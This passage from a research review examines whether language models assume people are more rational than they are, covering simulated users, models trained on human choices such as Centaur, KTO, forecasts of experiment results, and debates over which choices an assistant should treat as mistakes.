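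Another of Chen's comparisons avoids the problem because it groups messages by what the sales agent had just done, which the simulator could see. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were almost the same. A sales agent trained on this simulator would learn that pitching works far better than it does.

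No people checked the labels, although a model from another company gave similar results. Despite its title, the study also provides little evidence about customers who walk away, because each comparison required a message from a real parent. It therefore could not test whether a simulated parent would stop replying when a real one did.

### What real shoppers do next

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were similarly slow to leave when simulating Amazon shoppers. The study used records of 31,865 shopping sessions, 86% of which ended without a purchase. Models predicted each shopper's next action from what the shopper had seen and done so far. Models without special training predicted purchases too often and tended to predict that the shopper would continue when the real shopper closed the window.

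The best of these models, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86% of actions exactly. The test was hard because the model had to name the exact product or search phrase, and it saw the page's code without the pictures. The kinds of error are more informative than the score. Real shoppers searched repeatedly, while the models kept their first search and relied on filters. For example, one shopper typed "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, but Claude clicked on a product from the misspelled search.

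In Ge and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose gambles almost like an expected-value maximizer. In the shopping study, its errors closely resembled those of Claude, used as an ordinary chat model. Lu and colleagues suspect that both models buy too much because developers train and test shopping agents on completing purchases. If so, this error has a different cause from models' tendency to expect people to calculate expected values.

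### Reacting to the assistant

A simulator can have the right average level of frustration or disagreement and still react to the wrong things. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two shopping assistants, one deliberately made confusing and unhelpful. Across 4,146 conversations, the 897 human participants reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad assistant. All three types of simulator differed noticeably from people. Those that drew on real conversations adapted to the bad assistant more realistically than one that had only a prompt, even though its prompt told it to leave if it got too annoyed.

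*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares users' real next messages with simulated ones after 1,821 assistant replies that challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The replies come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of challenges and the same share of endorsements.

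GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another OpenAI model. The table shows how often users pushed back.

| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct belief | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect belief | 12.2% | 58.1% |

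In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Huang compares this to the "curse of knowledge", in which someone who knows the answer can't imagine not knowing it.

Excess knowledge may be only part of the explanation. When Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, it disputed endorsements of incorrect beliefs 41.3% of the time, down from 56.6%, but it disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before.

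The problem also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often, in up to 50% of cases after a challenge.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, GPT-6 Luna often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", which Huang did not count as pushing back. About half of these messages insisted on the original request, and counting them would cut the shortfall in its reaction from 12 percentage points to about 5. Second, the model that judged whether challenges were correct came from the same family as the simulator, so the two models may share mistaken beliefs. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the challenges instead, incorrect challenges roughly doubled the rate of pushing back for GPT-6 Luna (25% to 50%) and for real users (14% to 27%).

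### Which differences involve rationality

A simulated user is too rational if it chooses what is best for its own goals more often than people do. Most of the differences above don't fit that definition. Politeness has little to do with choosing well, and patience can be a mistake. Someone who spends half an hour with a useless chatbot over a $3 refund would usually do better to leave. A simulated parent who haggles over a matchmaking service they will never buy is also wasting time, since they would lose nothing by saying they don't want it. The extra purchases in the Amazon data are no more rational than closing the window without buying.

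Simulated users make fewer slips than real ones, which is the clearest sign that they are too rational. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The customer was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. These are failures of attention and memory, so the simulators lack some of the limits that define bounded rationality. A simulator has the full instructions in its prompt whenever it writes a message, whereas a person has to remember them or look back. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study had a similar advantage.

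Paid participants may take less care over an invented parcel than over their own, which would exaggerate this difference. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which an AI judge rated the participant's effort as reasonable, which could have hidden the difference. In a trial of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 15.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then created a simulated twin of each person from a detailed survey. The twins opened more of the recommended products than the people did (1.9 per session, compared with 1.2) and asked more follow-up questions. The researchers conclude that the twins searched exhaustively, while the people, being boundedly rational, relied on rules of thumb.

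The study's other figures make this doubtful. People clicked 11.7 times per session and the twins only 5.6 times, so people may have done more of their searching outside the chat. A twin picked the same product as its human in 1.3% of cases, but with so many similar monitors and jackets for sale, the mismatches don't show which of them chose better. The twins matched people's decisions on whether to buy, but this is weak evidence of similarity because every participant bought something.

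GPT-6 Luna's habit of correcting the user is closer to excessive rationality, but it concerns beliefs rather than choices. A simulated user who knows more physics than the real one will reject bad advice that the real one would follow. This could make a harmful answer look safe, even if the simulator chose exactly as a human with the same beliefs would.

Simulated people can also be less discerning than real ones. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), a real respondent doubted that a product with plant-based ingredients would give enough protection. A simulated respondent could instead treat the natural ingredients as a reason to buy because the product description did.

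None of these comparisons gave real and simulated users a choice in which one option was known to be better for them. The instructions in τ-bench often specify what to choose, for instance by telling the customer to ask for the cheapest desk lamp. Shopping records could provide a better test, because online stores sometimes list the same product at two prices. If a fifth of real shoppers paid the higher price for no benefit and simulated shoppers never did, the simulator would be too rational, which would matter for testing a shopping assistant.

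Such a test needs records of what people chose. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), some researchers instead compare simulated choices with the predictions of economic theory and treat agreement as a sign of a good simulation. The shopper who never overpays would get the better score by that standard.

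## Tests of ways to make models predict people better

Researchers have tried to correct models' assumptions about people by improving prompts, training on records of human choices, and changing what training rewards. They have mostly measured success by how well a model predicts or imitates people, which is easier to test than whether it helps them.

### Describing the person in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model more about the person it should imitate. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on decisions about online security and privacy, which people often make carelessly because they are trying to get something else done. The 30 tests come from 15 published studies of people. Some compare attitudes, some compare behavior, and some check relationships, such as whether people who worry more about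 privacy also see more risk. Scores range from 0 to 100 on each test, and the 12 models averaged between 50 and 64.

More capable models were often worse. GPT-4.1 came last, about ten points behind the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and giving GPT-5 more time to reason lowered its score slightly.

The researchers compared four kinds of persona: a list of age, sex, education and income; a life story; a description of the person's general attitude to privacy; and a description written for the specific situation being tested. The overall averages were within a point of one another, but answers to individual questions could differ greatly. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With the general descriptions, 61% of 759 simulated people gave the highest, most careful answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. The extra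 detail in the situation-specific descriptions raised the share giving the highest answer to 99%, and only one person mentioned lacking the equipment.

Situation-specific personas predicted behavior better than general ones. In one test, people were more willing to give a website real information when they saw a link to its privacy policy. Simulated people with general personas almost all gave fake information with or without the link. With situation-specific personas, all 100 gave fake information without the link, and 21 did so with it. But a persona written for a test can also hint to the model what the test is meant to find.

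Li and colleagues also tried a prompt based on bounded rationality and "privacy calculus", the theory that people weigh the risks of disclosure against its benefits. They told models to consider convenience, effort and trust instead of looking for the best possible decision. This raised the average score across four models by 2.55 points. Scores rose by 3.05 points for behavior and 3.36 for relationships, but fell by 1.85 for attitudes.

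The behavior scores are hard to interpret. They depend on a ratio, such as the share of simulated people who disclose something on a casual-looking website divided by the share who do so on a professional-looking one. A ratio of 1, meaning the design made no difference, scores 50. Larger ratios score higher, regardless of the size of the effect in the original study, and a score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behavior tests with the new prompt, but few real website designs have effects that large. The gain on behavior may therefore partly reflect simulations that exaggerate the effects of design. The median behavior score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.15.

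Telling a model that people are imperfect has had mixed results. Asking GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices brought its predictions closer to human choices. Letting a simulated matchmaking customer be bored made its average interest about the same as real customers'. But telling GPT-5-mini to act more like a person made it less realistic overall. A prompt can make a model expect more mistakes without specifying which mistakes people make.

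Pooling different models might help if their errors canceled out. Sun and colleagues tried this with their shopping data. When people shop for pleasure, they become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only one of the five kinds of cue made the pooled models do the same. That cue told the models what to focus on, which comes close to giving them the answer.

### Training on human choices

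Fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of data, can teach a model mistakes that a prompt would have to describe. The largest attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. (Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths worked on both Centaur and the 2024 paper about models' assumptions of rationality.)

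They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The experiments cover subjects including gambling, memory, learning and planning. The researchers rewrote each one as text, with the instructions followed by what a participant saw and did, trial by trial. They then trained the model to predict only the participant's responses, not the instructions. The training added new parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's and took about five days on one processor.

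Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants to test the resulting model. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, another offered three options instead of the two in the most similar training experiments, and a third used logic questions based on a law school admission test.

The table converts their published scores into the probability that each model typically gave to the response a person actually made (a geometric average).

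| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialized models, including one based on prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Its advantage on new tasks is less clear than it looks in the table. The specialized model for the three-option task was hardly better than chance (33%). On the logic questions, Centaur improved on Llama, but if the questions kept the admission test's usual five options, it did not beat the 20% that spreading the probability evenly would have given.

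Prediction is also easier than simulation, because the model is given the person's actual choices on every earlier trial. In a simulation, it continues from its own choices, so small errors can build up, as they did with the imitated Minecraft builders. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to simulate people in three experiments. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In another, it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies found among people, which matters because a model could match the average person without reproducing people at the extremes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on further tasks, including one where the better option changes partway through, and found that its simulated behavior differed systematically from people's even though its predictions were accurate.

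### What Centaur learned

Suppose half the participants in an experiment always press the left button and half always press the right. A program can correctly predict every trial after the first by assuming each participant will repeat their last press, without any information about what the buttons do.

Centaur seems to rely partly on patterns like this. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four, and did so again when the researchers replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. When they removed everything except the sequence of past choices, it still won on two. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that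 Centaur did worse than the specialized models on some tasks when the history of choices was removed.

Centaur made some use of the instructions, since its predictions were significantly better with the real ones. Using someone's past behavior is sensible, and habits are a large part of what a good forward model should capture. The weakness matters most for an assistant with a new user, because it has no earlier choices to use and has to predict her behavior from the situation.

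Other critics found that Centaur lacked some human limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics said it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. A simulated patient with such a memory would never forget the second half of a doctor's instructions. Training on ten million human choices had therefore not given Centaur basic human limits on memory and speed, at least outside the kinds of experiment in its training data.

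*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition. It proposes no mental mechanism, and the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced them. Binz and colleagues had reported that in a study of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%, so its training had made it better at predicting people specifically. But the objection is to the method, which could presumably have produced a model of the artificial agent instead. Binz and colleagues had not replied to Live Science's questions about the test with missing instructions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

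A model that predicts people's choices accurately without explaining the mechanism behind them is enough for some uses. A company that only wants to know how many customers will miss a warning can use one, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* accepts. A system that infers values also needs an account of the mechanism, because it has to separate what someone wants from the habits and errors that also affect her choices.

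*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, also trained models, using 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. People in these experiments mostly answered questions about opinions and intentions. On studies absent from its training, the best model matched the spread of people's answers 36% better than before fine-tuning, or 26% better in another version of the paper. For safety testing, matching the spread better is more useful than predicting the average better, because harm often depends on the unusual answers.

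### Arithmetic and explanations

Griffiths and colleagues also tested how little a model needs to learn before it can predict human choices. For *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a small language model from scratch, only on the kind of arithmetic needed to calculate expected values. They chose numbers like those people meet in daily life, where small amounts are more common than large ones. The model's internal representations of gambles and delayed rewards then predicted people's choices better than many traditional psychological models did.

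The researchers fitted a simple formula that connected the arithmetic model's internal representations, rather than its answers, to human choices. Those representations preserved distortions that came from practicing on some numbers more than others, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding that models which calculate expected values predict people badly. It suggests that some human-like errors can arise from experience with numbers, without any text about human psychology. The result covers only choices that depend mostly on arithmetic, so it does little to explain other behavior, such as why somebody skips the last line of a medical warning.

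In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), Zhu, Xie and colleagues, again including Griffiths, trained a model to reason in writing about a choice between gambles and then predict what people would do. Training rewarded predictions that matched the human data, so calculating the expected value and stopping there was no longer a good strategy. The trained model predicted choices well and gave readable explanations, which is good evidence that written reasoning doesn't have to make a model overestimate how rational people are. However, the reward didn't depend on whether the explanation was true, so the model could have learned to give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the participants' own.

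### Prospect theory in the training objective

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) put a theory of human bias into the training objective itself. Their method, *KTO*, is named after Kahneman and Tversky and trains a model on responses that people have marked as good or bad. Let r measure how much more likely the model has become to give a response since training began (as a logarithm), and let z be a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall. The value of a response is then:

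Good response: λ_D × σ(β(r − z))

Bad response: λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets how quickly it levels off, and the two λs set how much good and bad responses count. The model is trained to maximize the total value. If β is 1 and z is 0, raising r from 0 to 2 increases σ from 0.50 to 0.88 for a good response, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.10. The formula borrows prospect theory's reference point and its idea that people are less sensitive to each further gain.

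KTO matched or beat DPO, even though a good or bad mark contains less information than a comparison between two responses. KTO is also convenient because companies often have many of these marks and few comparisons. But it does not teach a model to predict biased choices. The curve describes how a person is assumed to value the model's output, and KTO does not fit it to the people who gave the ratings. With balanced data, the usual settings give both λs the same value, which leaves out loss aversion. A chatbot trained with KTO could still assume that its users calculate expected values.

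In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) extend this idea. They argue that PPO and GRPO, two methods that train a model on its own fresh responses, work well partly because a step meant to keep training stable resembles the way people distort probabilities. When they added such distortions to several methods, models trained on existing responses performed as well as models trained on fresh ones. The benefit was again cheaper training, so this line of work supports using prospect theory to design training formulas more than to correct how models picture people.

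### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that the problem is smaller than it looks comes from a study that used none of these training methods. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and then everyone answers the same question. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, then subtracted its average answer without the message from its average answer with it to estimate the message's effect.

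The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results, because the correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when its training data ended. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

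GPT-4 is also an old model, and the researchers did not need to tell it that people are irrational. Gambles may therefore be an unusually bad case, because a model can do an obvious calculation that most people don't do. A model has no similar calculation to do when it predicts how people will respond to a message about vaccines.

The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. One possible reason is that the simulated respondents took in every word of each message. Such overestimates hardly lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. For example, if three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the two sources made partly different mistakes.

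The other weakness is that an effect can vary between people. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, and an assistant often needs to know about that dependence. For example, a reminder might help forgetful people but annoy everyone else.

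### Averages, spreads and individuals

Suppose an employer reminds 1,000 people to join a savings plan. Of these, 400 would have joined without the reminder, 100 join only because of it, and 500 never join. The reminder therefore raises the share who join from 40% to 50%.

A model that gives every employee a 40% chance without the reminder and a 50% chance with it predicts both averages perfectly, but can't identify the 100 people who need reminding. If it predicted 60% and 70% instead, it would get both averages wrong but still get the 10-point effect right, because both predictions would be 20 points too high and the errors would cancel. It is therefore easier to predict an experiment's result than to predict how many people will do something, and easier to predict how many people will do it than which ones.

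A model can also get the average right and the spread wrong. If half of a product's customers rate it 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3. A simulation in which everyone answers 3 matches that average but gets every individual wrong, and someone relying on it wouldn't learn that half the customers hate the product.

Researchers can directly test how well a model predicts individuals by using digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave a language model each person's detailed survey answers and had it answer new questions as that person. The table gives the average accuracy, where 1 means the model's answers were identical to the person's and 0 means they were at opposite ends of the scale.

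| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed survey answers | 0.748 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 |

Twins given people's detailed answers did not score statistically significantly higher than twins given only demographics. Random answers score 0.629, so the twins closed only about a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, and facts such as age and sex were enough to produce nearly all of that improvement. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they were modeled on. The study also lists hyper-rationality as one of the five ways twins distort people, so the pattern from the gambling experiments appears in a much wider set of questions. *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) likewise reports that twins don't yet reproduce the views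 of the people they are modeled on.

A model can also predict people's choices correctly but get their reasons wrong. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, 94 women in India rated three sunscreens and explained their ratings. Adding a woman's reasons to her background and the product's features substantially improved predictions of whether she would buy. Simulated reasons were less reliable because they often repeated the product description. A simulation could predict the same low rating whether people find a sunscreen too expensive or distrust its claims. The company can lower the price to fix the first problem, but that may not help with the second.

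The researchers also note that simulated respondents tend to give moderate answers. To try to recover the extreme answers, they simulated a skeptic, an enthusiast and someone in between for each woman. This guarantees more variety, which is useful only if the method can tell which women are the skeptics.

### What each use needs

An assistant usually needs to predict one person. If it knows only that 40% of users find the best phone contract in a full list, it can choose a good default for everybody, such as a shortlist, which may help overall. But it will also give the shortlist to an expert who would have done better with the full list. The assistant can partly solve this by asking her, so predicting individuals matters less for it than for a system that has to act without asking.

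Harmlessness evaluation requires predicting the spread of people's responses, especially the dangerous ones. A good prediction of average effects can help a developer choose between two versions of a warning, because the developer only needs to know which works better. It is less useful for deciding whether the better version is safe. In the earlier bleach example, moving the warning to the first line raised the share of readers who heeded it from 85% to 97%. If a model predicted that 12-point gain but the real gain was half as large, 91% would heed the warning. There would then be 90 injuries per 100,000 readers, above the developer's limit of 50, instead of the predicted 30.

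Value learning has the hardest requirements, because even accurate predictions of someone's choices don't show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a perfect digital twin, since a twin only reproduces behavior. Learning a group's values from average answers can also hide disagreements, like the one between raters who preferred short answers and those who preferred long ones.

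### Whether better prediction has improved anything else

No study of these methods has shown that making a language model assume people are less rational improves assistance, harmlessness evaluation or value learning. Li and colleagues compared simulated answers with published studies, and Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on choices, response times and brain activity. KTO improved chatbots' responses but not their predictions of what people do.

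The closest evidence comes from other kinds of AI. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study and Vodrahalli and colleagues' work on displayed confidence, a more accurate model of people led to better results with real people. These results make it plausible that a better forward model would also help a chatbot. But both studies involved narrow tasks in which researchers could record people's behavior, build a model from it and use that model directly.

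Researchers could try the same with Centaur, which maintained its performance on standard machine-learning tests after fine-tuning. They would need to have Centaur predict the user's choices and another model give the advice, because a model trained to make the same choices as people may also recommend their mistakes. For harmlessness evaluation, a developer could check simulated readers' responses against those of real readers in a small trial. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated participants as unreliable replacements for people, and studies ways to use models' predictions without replacing human participants.

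Better prediction can also help people do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still tell someone which existing ones would work best.

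## Arguments about which choices an AI should treat as mistakes

Suppose a woman asks an assistant every Friday to buy her five lottery tickets. Each ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $10 million, so its expected value is $1 and she loses $5 a week on average. If she does this for 40 years, she will spend $20,800 and have about a 1 in 960 chance of ever winning.

An assistant with a good forward model will predict that she asks again next Friday, but it won't be able to tell why. She may believe that her numbers are due to come up. She may know the odds and enjoy imagining the house she would buy. Or she may have started years ago with some colleagues and never thought about it since. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching her for more Fridays would not show which explanation is right.

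When someone buys a $2 lottery ticket, an AI assistant can err by assuming she is too rational or not rational enough. If it assumes that she chooses well, it will infer that the ticket is worth at least $2 to her, which may be false if she misunderstands the odds. If it treats every failure to maximize expected value as a mistake, it may try to talk her out of something she enjoys.

### Separate models for expectations and behavior

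Liu and colleagues ask what alignment should mean when people choose differently from how they expect others to choose. They propose training one kind of model to match human expectations, without human tendencies such as sacrificing quality to save effort. A separate kind would match human behavior, including those tendencies, and would stand in for people in simulations. They suggest that imitating high-quality written answers may pull a model toward how their writers behave, while learning from ratings may pull it toward what raters expect of a chatbot. They did not test this hypothesis.

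The division works well for some products. A researcher who studies lottery players needs simulated people who buy tickets, while an accountant needs an assistant that adds up every column of figures, however tedious. But the woman's assistant needs both abilities in the same conversation. She expects it to choose the right draw and state the odds correctly. To explain the odds usefully, it also has to predict that she will skip a paragraph about probability but might read one sentence about her chance of winning over 40 years.

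One model could predict the user's choices while another gives the advice, as in the earlier idea of using Centaur for the predictions. But the assistant would still need a way to decide what to do with a prediction. A 95% chance that she will buy tickets next week doesn't determine whether the assistant should make buying easier or ask her about it.

"Expectation" can also mean either a forecast or a standard. A parent may expect a teenager home by ten, as a rule, and also expect him to be late, as a forecast. People are making a forecast when they expect others to be more rational than those others really are, while raters who expect a chatbot to be careful are applying a standard. An assistant should meet the standard, but if it shared the forecast, it might wrongly predict that the woman will stop buying tickets once she hears the odds.

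### Recovering the preferences behind the errors

Behavioral welfare economists, who study how to measure people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent, try to identify which choices are mistakes. They usually work out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treat that as what she wants, a method the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the idea in their book *Nudge*, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and complete self-control".

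The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turned this idea into a calculation. In their main example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about health risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's answers, then removes what counts as bias by using the real probabilities and giving losses the same weight as gains. The doctor then uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

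The same method could correct the woman's choices. Suppose each dollar matters equally to her, and her purchases are consistent with treating a 1 in 10 million chance as 1 in 4 million. A ticket then seems worth $2.50 to her. With the real probability it is worth $1, so the method implies that she would not buy it if she were thinking clearly.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that a departure from expected utility theory is not evidence of a mistake in reasoning, because the theory roughly describes which gambles people take, not how they reason about them. For example, someone who is told that a chance is 1% will say it is 1% when asked. She may choose as if she believed something else, but this doesn't show that she does.

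Inconsistent choices don't show which choice is the mistake either. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but $7.12 could be too high or $3.12 too low.

Leonard Savage, who developed axioms for expected utility theory, had preferences that broke them in the same way as the money managers' bets on the Dow Jones. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

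Savage then pictured the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, of which only 11 affected the choice. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, and decided he would not. He therefore reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had used a third preference to settle a conflict between two others. He was willing to accept the result, but nothing shows that it had been his real preference all along.

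Purification also assumes that a definite preference would remain once every error was removed. To test this, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but his reasons may not settle how much health a given pleasure is worth. If he then follows his inclination and takes whatever is at the front, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning.

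SuperReasoner's choice would then depend on the layout, just as Joe's does, so it can't show what Joe really prefers. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists. Like SuperReasoner, the woman could know everything about the odds and still have no fixed view of how much a week of daydreaming is worth.

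Some choices are still clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for the same electricity, because it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. By the same reasoning, the woman makes a mistake if she pays a website an extra dollar for a ticket she could buy elsewhere without the fee. But there is no similarly safe assumption about whether she would rather buy a ticket or not.

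Some defenders of purification reject the inner agent. Hausman thinks that people's preferences are often good evidence of what makes them well off, but that satisfying those preferences is not itself what makes them well off. On this view, a confused choice is weaker evidence of what is good for a person, and treating it that way does not seem to require an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within*, their reply to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

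*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality can explain purification without assuming an inner agent. For example, if a woman is saving for a house, thinks lottery tickets are a bad way to pay for one, and buys them with her savings, her attitudes conflict no matter how she reasoned. But the conflict alone doesn't show whether she should stop buying tickets or give up on the house.

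Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest method, which they call regularisation. A professional who has to decide for someone else can tidy that person's inconsistent choices into a usable model without claiming to have found their true preferences. Economists make a similar simplification when they model everyone as having one home, even though some people have two. Regularisation would suit an assistant that has to act when it can't reach the user, but if the user is available, the assistant can ask them instead.

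### Sensible shortcuts

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) develop resource rationality, the view that much apparent irrationality is a good use of limited mental resources. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several examples. Acting from habit saves the effort of planning. People may share inaccurate information because checking everything would take too much attention. They may also overestimate extreme events because they can only consider a few possibilities, and the extreme ones matter most. That could explain why the woman gives the jackpot so much weight.

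Her habit can be sensible in this way even if she would drop it after thinking it over. Suppose a review would take an hour, which she values at $20, and has a 10% chance of convincing her to stop. Stopping would save her an average of $5 a week. If she looks only one week ahead, the review is worth 50 cents and she is right to skip it. Over ten years it is worth about $260, so never doing it is much harder to defend.

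A value-learning system that assumes people are resource-rational can predict what kinds of error they are likely to make and give more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. A pension that the woman spent a month choosing would then count for more than tickets she buys from habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may narrow down what someone values in a way that a preference for simple explanations cannot.

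The weakness is that almost any habit looks sensible if thinking takes enough time or effort. To test the theory, researchers need to measure that time or effort independently of the behavior they want to explain. The theory also explains why the woman hasn't reconsidered, but not what she would decide if she did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to link preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". But SuperReasoner had all of these advantages and still might not have a settled preference.

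A shortcut that makes sense when she decides alone may be a poor one when she has an assistant. If the assistant can set out the costs in a minute, which is worth about 33 cents of her time, the review pays for itself in the first week.

### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are a poor target for a general-purpose assistant, however well it infers them. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes those don't settle which option they prefer. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them.

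Preferences also change over time. When they change because someone has learned more, an assistant can aim for what that person would want with full information. But suppose that after five years of playing the same lottery numbers, the woman has become anxious about missing a draw. Her new wish to play is no better informed than her old one, so this standard gives the assistant no reason to favor either.

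Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles. They think training on human ratings already works this way, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant doesn't presume to know what a user values, helps the user understand a hard choice without declaring one option best, and recognizes that the user's values can take priority over an immediate request. They leave the full standard for society to decide.

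Under these standards, what an assistant should do depends on what it is used for. An assistant that runs errands would normally just buy the tickets, but one that the woman uses to get out of debt should point out that she spends $520 a year on them, even if she would rather not hear it.

Roles are less helpful for deciding which choices are mistakes when a company defines them. An assistant in a lottery company's app, for example, has the job of selling tickets. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, generally gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's, but forbids anyone to use the models for manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to agree on the standards, which would give lottery players a say but take much longer than releasing an app.

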